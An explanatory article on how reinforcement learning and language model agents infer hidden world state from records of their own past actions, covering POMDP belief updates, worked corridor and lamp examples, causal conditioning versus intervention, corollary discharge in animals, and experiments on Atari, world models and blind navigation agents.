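# How agents infer the hidden state of the world from their own past actions

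## Background: acting when the state of the world is hidden

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly takes in information from its surroundings and acts on them. Examples include delivery robots, programs that play video games, and language models that run commands on a computer. Agents rarely see everything that matters to their task. A robot's camera shows a hallway but not which floor it is on, and a coding agent sees the output of its latest command but not most of the files it depends on. An agent can fill part of this gap from memory, and some of its most useful memories are of its own actions. Someone who has walked forty paces north through fog knows roughly where they are, even if they saw nothing on the way. Sailors call this dead reckoning: estimating one's position, or the state of the world, by adding up the expected effects of one's own actions. Much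 of the mathematics for combining such estimates with observations comes from control theory and operations research in the 1960s, and researchers now use it to describe agents that learned their behaviour from data.

### The standard model

At each step, the agent receives an observation (such as a camera image or a line of text), chooses an action, and receives a reward, a number that scores how well things are going. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its actions. Today it is usually a neural network, which reinforcement learning adjusts so that the agent's actions lead to more reward. The hidden state is the set of facts about the world that matter for the task but that the current observation does not show. The history is the full sequence of observations and actions so far, and the action record is the part of the history that contains only the agent's own actions.

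The usual formal model is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it as a tuple of six parts, (S, A, T, R, Ω, O):

- S is the set of possible states of the world. A state covers everything relevant, seen and unseen.
- A is the set of actions.
- T(s′ | s, a) is the transition model, the probability that the world ends up in state s′ if the agent takes action a in state s.
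- R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward for taking action a in state s.
- Ω is the set of possible observations.
- O(o | s′, a) is the observation model, the probability of observing o after action a has led to state s′.

Many authors add a starting distribution over states and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" refers to the assumption, built into T, that the next state depends only on the current state and action. *A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Monahan, 1982) adapts an earlier writer's comparison of the fully visible version of the model to a frog jumping between lily pads. In Monahan's version, fog covers the pond, so the frog no longer knows for certain which pad it is on.

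A policy that could see the state would need no memory, because the state already contains everything relevant about the past. An observation may leave some of that information out. Kaelbling and colleagues imagine a robot in a large office building whose policy uses only the latest camera view. The robot would act the same way in every hallway that looks the same, and if its policy is deterministic, it can get stuck in a loop. Some randomness helps it escape but also makes it wander. Baisero's lecture slides, *Partially Observable Control & Stateful Partially Observable RL (PORL)*, show this in a small maze where the agent sees only the three-by-three patch around it. A deterministic policy without memory fails to reach the goal from one of two directions. A random policy without memory reaches it from both, but inefficiently, and a deterministic policy with memory also reaches it from both.

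An agent's memory generally has to include its past actions. Baisero considers the objection that actions are not observations of anything, since the agent chose them, and answers that they may change a part of the state that no observation shows. For example, an agent that remembers every image but forgets which way it turned can lose track of where it is. The record of actions adds nothing only in special cases.

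### Updating a belief

The belief state is the probability distribution over hidden states given the history. (Formally it ranges over whole states; whatever part the agent can see, it simply knows.) An agent that knows T and O can keep its belief current without going back over the past. Suppose it holds belief b, takes action a and then receives observation o. It first predicts, using only the action:

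b̄(s′) = Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

Each state the world might have been in passes its probability on to the states that the action could have led to. The agent then corrects the prediction with the observation:

b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) · b̄(s′) / Pr(o | b, a)

The correction uses Bayes' rule to raise or lower the probability of each candidate state according to how probable the observation would be if that state were the true one. The denominator is the sum of the numerator over all states, which makes the new probabilities add up to one. The result, b′, becomes the b of the next step.

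A robot starts in cell 1 of a dark corridor and knows this. Each "right" command moves it one cell to the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves it where it is. The robot issues two such commands and observes nothing. Both succeed with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, exactly one succeeds with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, and both fail with probability 0.01. A faint lamp hangs in cell 3, and the robot's lamp detector fires with probability 0.8 in that cell and 0.1 anywhere else. If the detector now fires, multiplying each outcome's probability by the probability of the detector firing gives weights of 0.81 × 0.8 = 0.648, 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.018 and 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. Dividing these by their sum, 0.667, gives the last row below.

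| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After one "right" | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 |
| After two | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.81 |
| After the detector fires | 0.001 | 0.027 | 0.972 |

The robot gave cell 3 a probability of 0.81 using only its action record, its starting position and the reliability of its wheels. The detector alone would have given a similar figure of 0.8 when it fired, if the corridor had just these three cells and the robot had no idea which one it was in. Together they give 0.97. A silent detector would also have been evidence, and would have left cells 2 and 3 equally likely at about 0.49 each.

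Kaelbling and colleagues work through a similar case in which the robot never gets a positive signal. Their corridor has four cells with a recognisable goal in the third, and a failed move carries the robot in the opposite direction. The robot is equally likely to start in any of the other three cells. It tries to move east twice and does not see the goal either time. After that, it assigns a probability of 0.736 to being in the far right cell, because a robot that started to the left of the goal would probably have reached it.

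### Why the belief can replace the history

An agent's history grows without limit, but its belief over three cells is always three numbers, and it can act just as well using the belief in place of the history. To see why, consider a conditional plan, such as "do this, and if you then see that, do the other". By the Markov assumption, the plan's expected reward, V(s), depends only on the state s in which it begins. An agent unsure of the state should value the plan at Σₛ b(s) · V(s). Two histories that lead to the same belief therefore give every plan the same value, so any plan that is best after one is also best after the other. Statisticians call a summary with this property a sufficient statistic.

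*Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (Åström, 1965) was among the first papers to formulate the control problem. Monahan credits the general proof of sufficiency to Charlotte Striebel, who was working at about the same time. Kaelbling and colleagues brought the theory to artificial intelligence. They split the agent into a state estimator, which updates the belief, and a policy, which maps beliefs to actions.

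The proof needs the whole distribution rather than a single best guess, because the agent's next action should also depend on how uncertain it is. For example, an office robot that is equally likely to be on the fourth or the seventh floor should go and read a sign. Baisero describes a harder case, in which one exit is good, the other is bad, and only a priest standing elsewhere can tell the agent which is which. The best strategy is to walk away from both exits, ask the priest, remember the answer and come back, which Baisero calls easy to carry out but "deviously hard to discover".

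The proof also holds only if the agent's model is correct. Kaelbling and colleagues define reward as a function of the belief, and they note that the agent therefore seems to earn reward "for merely believing that it is in good states". They answer that a correct estimator makes the belief match the true probabilities, so the expected reward is real. That answer fails if the model is wrong. If the corridor robot's wheels grip only half the time, two commands put it in cell 3 with probability 0.25, but its belief will still be 0.81.

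Correct models are hard to obtain, and exact updating takes a lot of computation even with one. The sum over states becomes infeasible when there are very many states or a continuum of them, so engineers use approximations. The Kalman filter represents the belief as a bell curve. A particle filter represents it as a set of weighted guesses, which can express "fourth floor or seventh" where a bell curve would center around the fifth or sixth. Gupta, Crowe and colleagues (2026) write in *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* that computing beliefs before acting is routine in aerospace and robotics but is rarely done explicitly in mainstream reinforcement learning.

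### Where a trained agent keeps its history

Reinforcement learning instead gives the network some access to its past and lets it learn through training how to use it. The simplest way is to feed in the last few inputs together. Four video frames, for example, are enough to show which way a ball is moving. Murphy (2024) points out in *Reinforcement Learning* that the network then has no access to anything that happened before those inputs.

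A recurrent network carries a vector of numbers from each step to the next and revises it as new input arrives. Papers usually call this vector the network's "hidden state", but "hidden vector" avoids confusion with the hidden state of the world, which is outside the agent. The vector can in principle hold traces of the entire past, but they must all fit into a fixed number of entries. A transformer, the kind of network behind language models, instead keeps earlier inputs, or the activations computed from them, in a context and uses those relevant to the current step. *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that recurrent networks and transformers are the most widely used memories in the field, and that transformers have had a more modest effect on reinforcement learning than on language.

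Designers choose whether an agent's memory includes its past actions. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, give their networks the previous action along with each new observation. A stack of video frames doesn't record actions, so a network that sees only the frames can infer them only from their visible effects.

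For a language model agent, the context is text containing the user's request, the agent's own commands and reasoning, and whatever came back. In *PABU* (Jiang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), the standard agent conditions each action on this full history as a growing prompt, and both the dynamics of its environment and the ideal mapping from history to belief are unknown. The context may contain all the evidence about the current state without stating what that state is. If a file listing appears near the top and a delete command further down, the model has to combine the two to know that the file is gone. The central criticism of existing agents in *Beyond Memory* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is that more history, or better organised history, is still a record of the past and not a coherent estimate of the present. Long tasks add another difficulty when the agent compresses old text into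 a summary. *Meta-Cognitive Memory Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) expresses this by replacing the history with the summary in the definition of belief. If the summary omits the delete command, even perfect reasoning from it can produce a false belief about the file.

Nobody programs the predict and correct steps of the belief update into a recurrent network or a language model, and ordinary reward training doesn't explicitly involve beliefs. There is still some reason to expect a belief to form. Lambrechts and colleagues observe that their network computes its new hidden vector from the old vector, the last action and the new observation, which are the same kinds of input that the belief update takes. The hidden vector could therefore hold a belief, but this doesn't show that training puts one there.

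An agent can store its history and act well on it without having learned a belief update in its memory. Wang, He and Jin (2026), in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, froze the recurrent part of their agents at its random starting values and trained only the layers around it. The frozen agents could recall inputs over hundreds of steps and were competitive with fully trained ones on a wide range of tasks, with modest losses on a few. Their recurrent networks had learned nothing, but their output still contained scrambled information about past inputs, and the trained layers downstream learned to extract what each task required. However, Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents with frozen memories failed at tasks that required counting.

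A trained agent's state estimate is whatever it holds internally that serves as a belief state, exact or not. To test whether an agent has one and how good it is, researchers most often use a probe, a small model trained to predict a chosen quantity, such as the robot's cell, from another network's internal activations. If the probe predicts well on cases it was not trained on, the activations carry information about that quantity, though the network may not use it. In *State Trace Rationale as Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning*, for example, Nasir, James and colleagues (2026) saved copies of their gridworld agents at forty points during training and fitted probes to each copy to see how easily they could predict from its activations whether the target was in view and which stage of the task the agent had reached.

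## What a record of one's own actions can reveal

The corridor robot could estimate its position from its commands because each command moved it. Even an action that changed nothing can help an agent infer the hidden state. The agent may need to know what it did to interpret what it then observed, or its choice may reflect something it knew at the time and has since forgotten. A past action can therefore be useful as a cause of the hidden state, as context for an observation, or as a trace of forgotten knowledge. One action may be all three, but an agent needs different knowledge to use it in each way.

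### Cause, context and trace

An action is a cause if it changes the state, meaning that the transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a) differ between actions. Dead reckoning relies on this. An action can also make earlier observations useless. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis, 2011) uses a test problem in which two agents face two doors, with a tiger behind one and a treasure behind the other. If both agents listen, each hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. Hearing it on the left twice raises an agent's probability that the tiger is there from 0.5 to 0.97. Opening either door puts the tiger behind a random door again, and the agents do not observe what happened. An agent that forgot it had opened a door would still put the probability that the tiger is on the left at 0.97, when it should be 0.5.

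An action provides context for an observation when the probability of that observation in a given state, O(o | s′, a), depends on the action. Suppose one of two levers gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the agent doesn't know which is which. It pulls one at random and gets a reward. If it knows that it pulled the left lever, the probability that the left one is better rises from 0.5 to 0.8. If it doesn't know which lever it pulled, the probability stays at 0.5. It would also stay at 0.5 if the agent knew which lever it had pulled but not whether it got a reward.

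The belief update uses the last action in both the transition function T and the observation function O. In *On Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2018) therefore give their network each action paired with the observation that followed it. They criticise an earlier design that processed actions and observations separately. An agent can learn little from a list of its lever pulls and a list of rewards if it can't tell which reward followed which pull.

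An action is a trace if the agent chose it using information about the state that it no longer has. Write m for what the agent still remembers. The action is a trace if P(a | s, m), the probability of choosing it, varies with the state s. Suppose a lamp is red or green with equal probability. An agent sees the lamp, presses a left button with probability 0.9 if it is red and 0.2 if it is green, and otherwise presses a right button. It then loses its memory of the lamp but remembers pressing left. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the lamp was red is

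0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.82

The press did not affect the lamp, and the agent observed nothing afterwards.

An agent with a complete memory learns nothing new about the current state from its own choice of action. Gasse, Grasset and colleagues (2021) point out in *Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data* that in the standard POMDP, an action is always independent of the current state given the history, because the agent chose it using only that history and perhaps a random number. An action can reveal more about the state when whoever chose it saw more than whoever is now reasoning about it. In one of their examples, a robot learns from recordings of human drivers, who have a wider view than its camera. The drivers brake for a pedestrian the camera has not yet picked up, so their braking is evidence that the pedestrian is there. Similarly,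 an agent that has forgotten part of its past can learn about the state from its earlier actions, because it may have chosen them using information it no longer has.

### When the record is redundant

An agent with a fixed, deterministic policy π does not need to store its actions if it remembers every observation. Its first action was π(o₁), which it can compute again. It can then use that action to compute its second, π(o₁, a₁, o₂), and so on up to the present. Oliehoek and colleagues use this result to reduce the number of policies they have to consider. In a three-step version of the tiger problem, with three actions and two possible sounds, there are 43 histories of actions and sounds at which an agent might have to act. A deterministic policy needs to specify an action only for each of the 7 histories of sounds alone.

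The agent still has to take into account that it opened a door, but it can work out that it did so.

Conditional mutual information measures what the record adds:

I(S; A | O) = H(S | O) − H(S | O, A)

S is the hidden state, A is the action record, and O is the set of observations the agent has kept. H is entropy, the average remaining uncertainty in bits, which is 0 for a certainty and 1 for a fair coin. If the observations determine the actions, the two terms on the right are equal and the record adds 0 bits. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Undercomplete POMDPs* (2020) uses the same fact in a proof, where a deterministic policy gives one action sequence probability 1 given the observations and every other sequence probability 0. In the lever example, the agent pulled at random, so its observations did not determine its action. Knowing which lever it pulled reduces its uncertainty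 from 1 bit to 0.72, a gain of 0.28 bits. If it had followed a fixed rule of pulling the left lever first, a record of the pull would have added nothing.

The argument assumes that the agent has a deterministic, unchanging policy and a complete memory of its observations. Each of these assumptions often fails in practice.

When an agent acts randomly, its record of its actions can hold information that its observations lack. If a robot with reliable wheels flips a coin to decide whether to go left or right in the dark, its action record provides one bit of information about which way it went, and its observations provide none. Many agents act randomly, even though an agent with perfect recall can do as well with a deterministic policy as with any random one, as Sinha and Mahajan (2024) explain in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*. Reinforcement learning agents usually act randomly some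 of the time during training in order to explore. Zhu and colleagues' agent started by choosing all its actions at random and was still choosing one in ten that way after a million iterations. Language models usually draw their output at random from a set of probabilities. An agent that randomly picks one deterministic policy at the start and then sticks to it doesn't need a record of each action, because it only has to remember which policy it picked.

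Complete memory is even rarer. Zhu and colleagues trained their network on sequences of ten steps, although a single Atari game can last thousands. *Belief Memory* (2026) describes existing agents' external memories, which they query using the current observation, as compressed approximations of the belief state. Once an agent loses an old observation, it can no longer recompute the actions that depended on it, so remembering those actions gives it information about what it saw. This is true even with a deterministic policy. If the lamp agent had always pressed left for red and right for green, it could infer the lamp's color from its memory of the press.

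An agent with incomplete memory may also do better by acting randomly. Sinha and Mahajan show that random policies can outperform deterministic ones when the agent acts on a limited summary of its history. The memoryless maze agent, for example, needed randomness to reach its goal from both directions. If an agent with incomplete memory does act randomly, the lost observations and the randomness are each a reason to keep a record of its actions.

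The assumption of a fixed policy fails during training because the policy keeps changing. Zhu and colleagues' agent learned from a store of up to 400,000 past steps, and earlier versions of its network had chosen the actions in many of them. Recomputing those actions with the current network could give the wrong ones, so the store has to include the actions themselves.

Even when all the assumptions hold, 0 bits means only that the information is available in principle. To recover its actions, a network would have to rerun its past decisions from the beginning, and it may not learn to do so. Experiments that add or remove past actions as inputs directly test whether it does.

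### Conditioning and intervention

An agent can update on an action by conditioning or by intervention. Conditioning treats the action as evidence about both its causes and its effects. Intervention, written do(a), treats the action as set from outside, so it is evidence only about its effects. The notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality.

Gasse and colleagues illustrate the difference with a door, a light and two buttons. The light is red 60% of the time and green otherwise. Button A opens the door when the light is red, and button B opens it when the light is green. Suppose a colourblind agent watches someone with normal vision who always presses the correct button. The door opens every time, so P(open | A) and P(open | B) are both 1. If the agent presses a button itself without knowing the colour, A opens the door 60% of the time and B opens it 40% of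 the time, so P(open | do(A)) = 0.6 and P(open | do(B)) = 0.4. Unlike the other person's press, the agent's own press is not evidence about the light, because the agent chose the button without knowing the colour.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, put the two updates side by side. For a hidden state s that was already in place when the agent acted, and an observation o that followed, they are, up to a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one:

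P(s | a, o) ∝ P(s) · P(a | s) · P(o | s, a)

P(s | do(a), o) ∝ P(s) · P(o | s, a)

Intervening on an action, rather than conditioning on it, removes only the factor P(a | s), which is the trace. The context factor P(o | s, a) remains. Dead reckoning also survives intervention, because do(a) still changes the belief about a variable that the action itself determines, as Ortega and colleagues show.

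The two updates agree when the history h is complete, because the probability of the action is then π(a | h), which is the same for every state and cancels. This is why the belief update in the previous section has no term for the policy. Ortega and colleagues add that when people in control theory and reinforcement learning speak of "conditioning" on an action, they are actually computing the second formula.

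Conditioning on a past action and treating it as an intervention can give different results when the history is incomplete, and which one is right depends on what the agent knew when it acted. The lamp agent should condition, because it saw the lamp before choosing its button. If it had pressed a button without looking, it should treat the press as an intervention. Conditioning would then be self-delusion, because the agent would take its press as evidence about a lamp it never saw. Ortega and colleagues demonstrate this error with a choice between two boxes and conclude that "one cannot learn from one's own actions, but only from their effects". That is true of an agent that never had the information, but one that had it and forgot can learn from its own actions.

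### How much a trace is worth

The lamp agent's inference depends on what caused the press. Suppose 20% of the time something overrides the policy and presses either button with probability one half. The probability of a left press is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82 if the lamp is red and 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.26 if it is green. The table compares this case with the original policy and a coin flip. The last column gives the mutual information between the lamp and the press, in bits.

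| How the agent came to press | Left if red | Left if green | Belief in red after "left" | Belief in red after "right" | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy that saw the lamp | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| Same policy, overridden 20% of the time | 0.82 | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Coin flip | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The agent remembers the same thing in every row, "I pressed left". Overriding a fifth of its actions removes about two fifths of the information. In the last row, conditioning and intervention give the same answer because a coin flip is equally likely to produce "left" whatever the colour of the lamp. Conditioning is correct as long as P(a | s) describes the process that produced the action. The agent makes an error if it uses the first row's probabilities for a press that came from one of the other two rows.

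To use a trace, then, an agent needs to know its own policy. *Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments* (2018) notes that a model of the environment gives the probabilities of everything except the actions, and that the policy gives the probabilities of those. An agent can use causes and context with only a model of the world, but for traces it also needs to know the policy it had when it acted, which may differ from its current one if training has changed it since. It also helps to know which actions were its own. The 0.76 in the table is an average for an agent that can't tell whether a press was an override. With a log that marks the overrides, the agent could use 0.82 for its own presses and 0.5 for the others.

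Traces also become less informative as the world changes. If there is a 30% chance that the lamp has changed colour since the press, the 0.82 probability falls to 0.63 for its current colour. *An Economic Approach to the Psychology of Change* (Hirshleifer and Welch, 2001) models a version of this problem in which a decision-maker can see its past actions but has forgotten the reasons for them. In a stable environment, its best response is to stick with old policies more than it would with full memory, because the old choice probably had a good reason that still applies. In a volatile environment, it can instead become more ready to follow new signals. *Institutional Memory, Inertia and Impulsiveness* (Welch and Hirshleifer) finds that a firm can also become more ready to follow new signals when it has followed its policy only briefly, since its previous decisions are then not very informative.

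Baliga and Ely (2011), in *Mnemonomics*, apply similar reasoning to sunk costs, which standard economic advice says to ignore. In their model, an investor forecasts a project's value, pays to start it, and later decides whether to pay to finish it. By then the investor may have forgotten the forecast but still remember the first payment. A large payment suggests that the forecast was optimistic, so a rational investor should be more willing to finish. But if high costs at the start tend to come with high costs later, a large first payment is also a sign of lower profit, which should make the investor less willing to finish.

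In Baliga and Ely's experiment, start-up costs were unrelated to completion costs. Participants who could see all the relevant figures were less willing to finish projects that had been expensive to start. The pattern reversed when participants had to rely on their memory of a project's value. They were then roughly 20 to 30% more likely to finish if the start-up cost was large. This reversal fits the theory, but the behaviour of the fully informed participants does not follow directly from it, since they had no reason to consider the sunk cost. Baliga and Ely claim only partial support for the theory.

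### The copy of a motor command

Whenever animals move, they need to take their own actions into account to interpret what they sense. If the image on the retina shifts to the right, either the world has moved or the animal has turned left. In 1950, two research groups independently proposed that the nervous system tells these apart by sending the senses a signal derived from the motor command. Fukutomi and Carlson (2020) recount both discoveries in *A History of Corollary Discharge*.

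When the scene around a blowfly moves, the fly reflexively turns with it, which keeps its view steady. When the fly turns by itself, the scene also moves across its eyes, but the reflex does not pull it back. To test whether the reflex simply switches off during voluntary movement, the German researchers von Holst and Mittelstaedt rotated a fly's head by 180 degrees, which reversed the direction in which the scene appeared to move. If the reflex were off, this should have made no difference, but once the fly began to turn in either direction, it kept circling. They concluded that the fly uses an "efference copy" of its command to turn to cancel the visual motion it expects. With the head upside down, the motion came from the opposite direction, so the copy added to the signal it should have cancelled.

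In the United States, Sperry saw similar circling in fish after rotating one eye and covering the other. He called the internal signal a "corollary discharge". *A primer on corollary discharges* (Whitford and Ford, 2026) explains that many researchers now prefer this term because the signal isn't always a literal copy of the command. It can also carry detailed predictions. The brain's response to sound is weaker when people hear their own voice as they speak, but not when experimenters distort the voice they hear.

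### Agents that do not know what they did

Some theorists doubt that animals need such a copy. Many of them work on active inference, a framework from neuroscience that treats both perception and the choice of actions as approximate Bayesian inference. In much of this work, the agent has no access to its past actions and has to infer them from its observations. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) compares such agents with otherwise similar ones that know their past actions.

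An action-aware agent uses the actions it took to update one set of beliefs about the past. An action-unaware agent considers every sequence of actions it might have taken and scores how well each explains its observations. It then combines these scores with how promising each sequence looks for the remaining steps. For n past states and m candidate sequences, the computation needed to estimate the past grows with n × m instead of n, and m grows exponentially with the length of the task.

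The two kinds of agent performed similarly. In a T-shaped maze with 64 possible sequences, all ten aware agents reached the goal consistently from episode 33, apart from a few lapses, and all ten unaware agents did so from episode 36. In a three-by-three grid with 256 sequences, both groups first reached a 100% success rate at episode 37 or 38. Both groups then became less reliable, and the unaware agents' success rate dropped more sharply.

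These tasks suited the unaware agents, however. The agents could see exactly where they were at every step, and each move had a fixed result. Once they had learned these results, they could largely infer their moves from the changes in their position, much as in the redundancy argument. An agent that had pulled one of two levers at random and seen only the reward could not do the same. Either pull would explain the reward equally well, so the agent could not work out which lever was better, however much more it computed.

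## Reinforcement learning agents that keep track by what they have done

Researchers have compared agents that receive their past actions as an input with similar agents that do not. Adding past actions made a large difference on some tasks and almost none on others, depending mostly on how much the observations already showed about the state of the world.

### Games with missing frames

Zhu and colleagues ran an early test of this kind on five Atari games. Their paired design, an "action-specific deep recurrent Q-network", estimates how much future reward each possible action would bring. They compared it with a recurrent network that received only frames and with the unpaired design they had criticised. Each network learned the normal games and "flickering" versions in which every frame had a 50% chance of being entirely black. The table gives average scores over 50 plays, and higher is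 better.

| Game | Normal: frames only | Normal: unpaired actions | Normal: paired actions | Flickering: frames only | Flickering: unpaired actions | Flickering: paired actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 18.3 | 18.6 | 18.5 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 7.0 |
| Chopper Command | 1,790 | 1,455 | 1,648 | 1,090 | 1,040 | 1,608 |
| Asteroids | 984 | 1,097 | 1,025 | 871 | 1,033 | 1,040 |
| Double Dunk | −12.8 | −13.0 | −15.2 | −14.4 | −13.0 | −13.0 |
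| Frostbite | 2,412 | 2,246 | 2,291 | 674 | 393 | 2,003 |

With a normal screen, the action record did not clearly help, and the network without it had the best score in three of the five games. With a flickering screen, the paired network beat the frames-only network in all five games and scored three times as much in Frostbite. A black frame hides where the player's character has gone, but the joystick commands still show which way it went.

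The unpaired network received the same actions but gained much less from them. In flickering Frostbite and Chopper Command, it did worse than the network that received no actions. The size of the action input also mattered. When Zhu and colleagues first attached the action directly to the image features, as 18 numbers next to 3,136, the network performed poorly. It improved once they expanded the action to 512 numbers. An experiment in which past actions don't help may therefore only show that the network received them in a form it couldn't use well.

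The agents did not act randomly during these final plays, so by the redundancy argument the frames-only network could have inferred its own actions from what it had seen. Its low scores suggest it had not learned to. Averaging over 50 plays evens out luck within the games but not luck in training, so the size of the gaps is less certain than their direction.

### When the command explains the result

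In *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs* (2022), Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov tuned ordinary recurrent agents to compete with specialised methods, partly by trying different combinations of observations, past actions and past rewards as inputs. The tuned agents matched or beat the specialised methods on 18 of 21 tasks.

Two of their small navigation tasks show when the action record should matter. In the task called Wind, the agent sees its position, and a constant wind of unknown strength pushes it at every step:

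next position = position + action + wind

Suppose the agent tries to move 0.10 to the right but moves only 0.06. The wind must have pushed it 0.04 to the left. If the agent didn't know what it had tried to do, many different winds could explain the same movement. The best agent for this task received its past actions as input.

In Semi-Circle, the goal's location is hidden, and the agent earns a reward only when it is close enough to the goal. The agent needs to remember where it was when it got the reward, and it can observe its position directly. Knowing how it got there would not help it locate the goal. The best agent for this task received past rewards but not past actions.

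Their other results are harder to explain. In eight tasks, a simulated robot could observe its positions or its velocities but not both, and the settings that did best overall included past actions. Adding past rewards as well raised the score on one of these tasks from 982 to 1,345, probably because the reward partly depended on the robot's unseen speed. In five other tasks, the robot's density and friction varied from one episode to the next. The best settings for these tasks used observations alone, even though past actions should help for the same reason as in Wind, since a body with more friction responds differently to the same action.

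Part of the reason may be that past actions were a redundant input. The best agents on those five tasks learned with TD3, an algorithm that produces a deterministic policy, so they could in principle have reconstructed their commands. However, the best agent in Wind also used TD3. Chance could also have affected the results, because Ni and colleagues picked the best of many combinations of inputs, algorithms and memory lengths, with four training runs for each. An input missing from the winning combination may therefore still be useful.

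The agents in a task called Key-to-Door received no record of their past actions, even though success depends on an earlier action. The agent can pick up a key in the first phase, can't see the key afterwards, and can open a door in the last phase only if it picked up the key. An agent that received only images opened the door 99.6% of the time. It may have remembered the images from when it picked up the key, or it may have learned to pick up the key every time, in which case it didn't need to remember anything.

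### Motion that a still image hides

A more recent experiment by Liu, Lian and colleagues (2026) tests the action record more directly. It uses *PACE-WM*, a world model, which is a network that predicts what will happen if an agent takes certain actions. The model learns from recordings without rewards and has no learned policy. Instead, a planner uses it to predict the results of hundreds of candidate action sequences, then refines the sequences whose predicted result looks most like an image of the goal. The agent carries out the resulting plan for 25 steps, looks again and replans if necessary.

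The model receives only the current image, which shows where a robot arm is but not how fast or in which direction it is moving. A small recurrent network therefore summarises the actions the agent has carried out so far, and the model uses this summary to adjust the first few actions of each candidate plan before predicting their effects. Past commands help indicate the arm's velocity because they caused its motion, so the agent is in effect using dead reckoning to estimate velocity instead of position.

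Liu and colleagues trained versions of the model with no history, with a history of images and with a history of actions, and used the same planner for all of them. The table gives the percentage of goals reached, averaged over three training runs.

| Task | No history | Past images | Past actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher (swing a two-jointed arm to a target) | 84.0 | 86.0 | 98.0 |
| TwoRoom (move between two rooms) | 97.3 | 97.3 | 100.0 |
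| PushT (push a T-shaped block into place) | 96.7 | 93.3 | 98.0 |
| Cube (move a cube with a robot arm) | 94.0 | 93.3 | 96.0 |

The action history made a clear difference only on Reacher. On the other tasks it added 1.3 to 2.7 points, about as much as the results varied between training runs, and the model without history was already close to 100%. Encoding the actions more crudely, with a single linear layer, lowered success on PushT and Cube by two points compared with no history.

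On Reacher, this particular network did not extract the arm's motion well from past images, whereas the commands provided it in a more convenient form. The low figure for past images therefore does not mean that they lack the information.

To confirm that hidden motion explained the gain, Liu and colleagues made pairs of Reacher situations with the arm in nearly the same position but moving in opposite directions. With a limit of 25 steps, the model with past actions succeeded in 97% of cases, compared with 75% for the model with past images and 59% for the model with no history. When they produced the motion with new random commands instead of replaying recorded ones, the model with past actions still succeeded in 96% of cases, but the model with past images fell to 64%, about the same as the model with no history. The gaps were much smaller with a limit of 50 steps, which let the planner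 look again and correct its course.

They also tested the effect of changing the record, using pairs of similar-looking states with different velocities. They applied the same future actions to both states and checked whether the model's prediction 25 steps ahead was closer to the state's own future or to its partner's. It was closer to the state's own future in 93% of cases with the correct record, 50% (chance) without it, and 47% with the record in reverse order. This fell to 2% when they swapped the records within each pair but kept the images the same, so the predictions followed the record.

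This is stronger evidence than a difference in scores, because it shows that the model used the content and order of its past actions. It also shows that a false record can completely mislead such a model. Smaller errors had less effect. Deleting two of the 25 actions reduced accuracy to 88%, and adding a little noise to all of them did not change accuracy.

### Finding a way through a house without seeing it

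*Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed study of what such an agent remembers. The agents learned to reach a given point, such as five metres north and two metres west of the start, in digital copies of real houses. At each step, an agent could move forward 25 cm, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop. It succeeded if it stopped within 20 cm of the target in at most 2,000 steps.

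The agents are "blind" in that they have no camera, no sense of touch and no collision sensor. At each step, the recurrent network receives:

- the position of the target relative to the start
- the agent's current position and heading relative to the start, from a sensor that makes no errors
- its distance from the target, capped at half a metre, so that it knows when to stop
- the action it has just taken

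Wijmans and colleagues describe the agents as sensing only their own motion, and mention the last two inputs in an appendix. The sensor gives the agents their position, so they don't need dead reckoning. The hidden state is the layout of the house, which they can discover only by bumping into things.

In houses they had never visited, the agents reached the target 95.1% of the time. Their path efficiency was 62.9%. This measure divides the length of the shortest route by the length of the route taken, and counts a failed trip as zero. An earlier agent with a depth camera had a similar success rate (94.0%) but a much higher efficiency (83.0%). Wijmans and colleagues also tested a simple hand-written rule, which heads straight for the target and follows the wall whenever it hits one. Even when they gave it the better direction to turn at each wall, its efficiency was only 46%.

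The trained agents also spent most of their time following walls because they did not know the layout. When Wijmans and colleagues instead trained agents in a single house with fixed coordinates, the agents memorised nearly perfect routes and did not follow walls, but they never reached the target in a different house.

Wijmans and colleagues tested how far back the agents' memory goes. Agents without memory almost never succeeded. When trained agents could use only their most recent steps, performance kept improving until the limit reached about a thousand steps, in which an agent travels 89 metres on average. These agents had not trained with a limit, so the test could exaggerate how much memory they need. Agents that trained with a limited memory from the beginning did better at the same length. But even with 256 steps, the longest memory that was practical to train, they fell short of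 agents with no limit.

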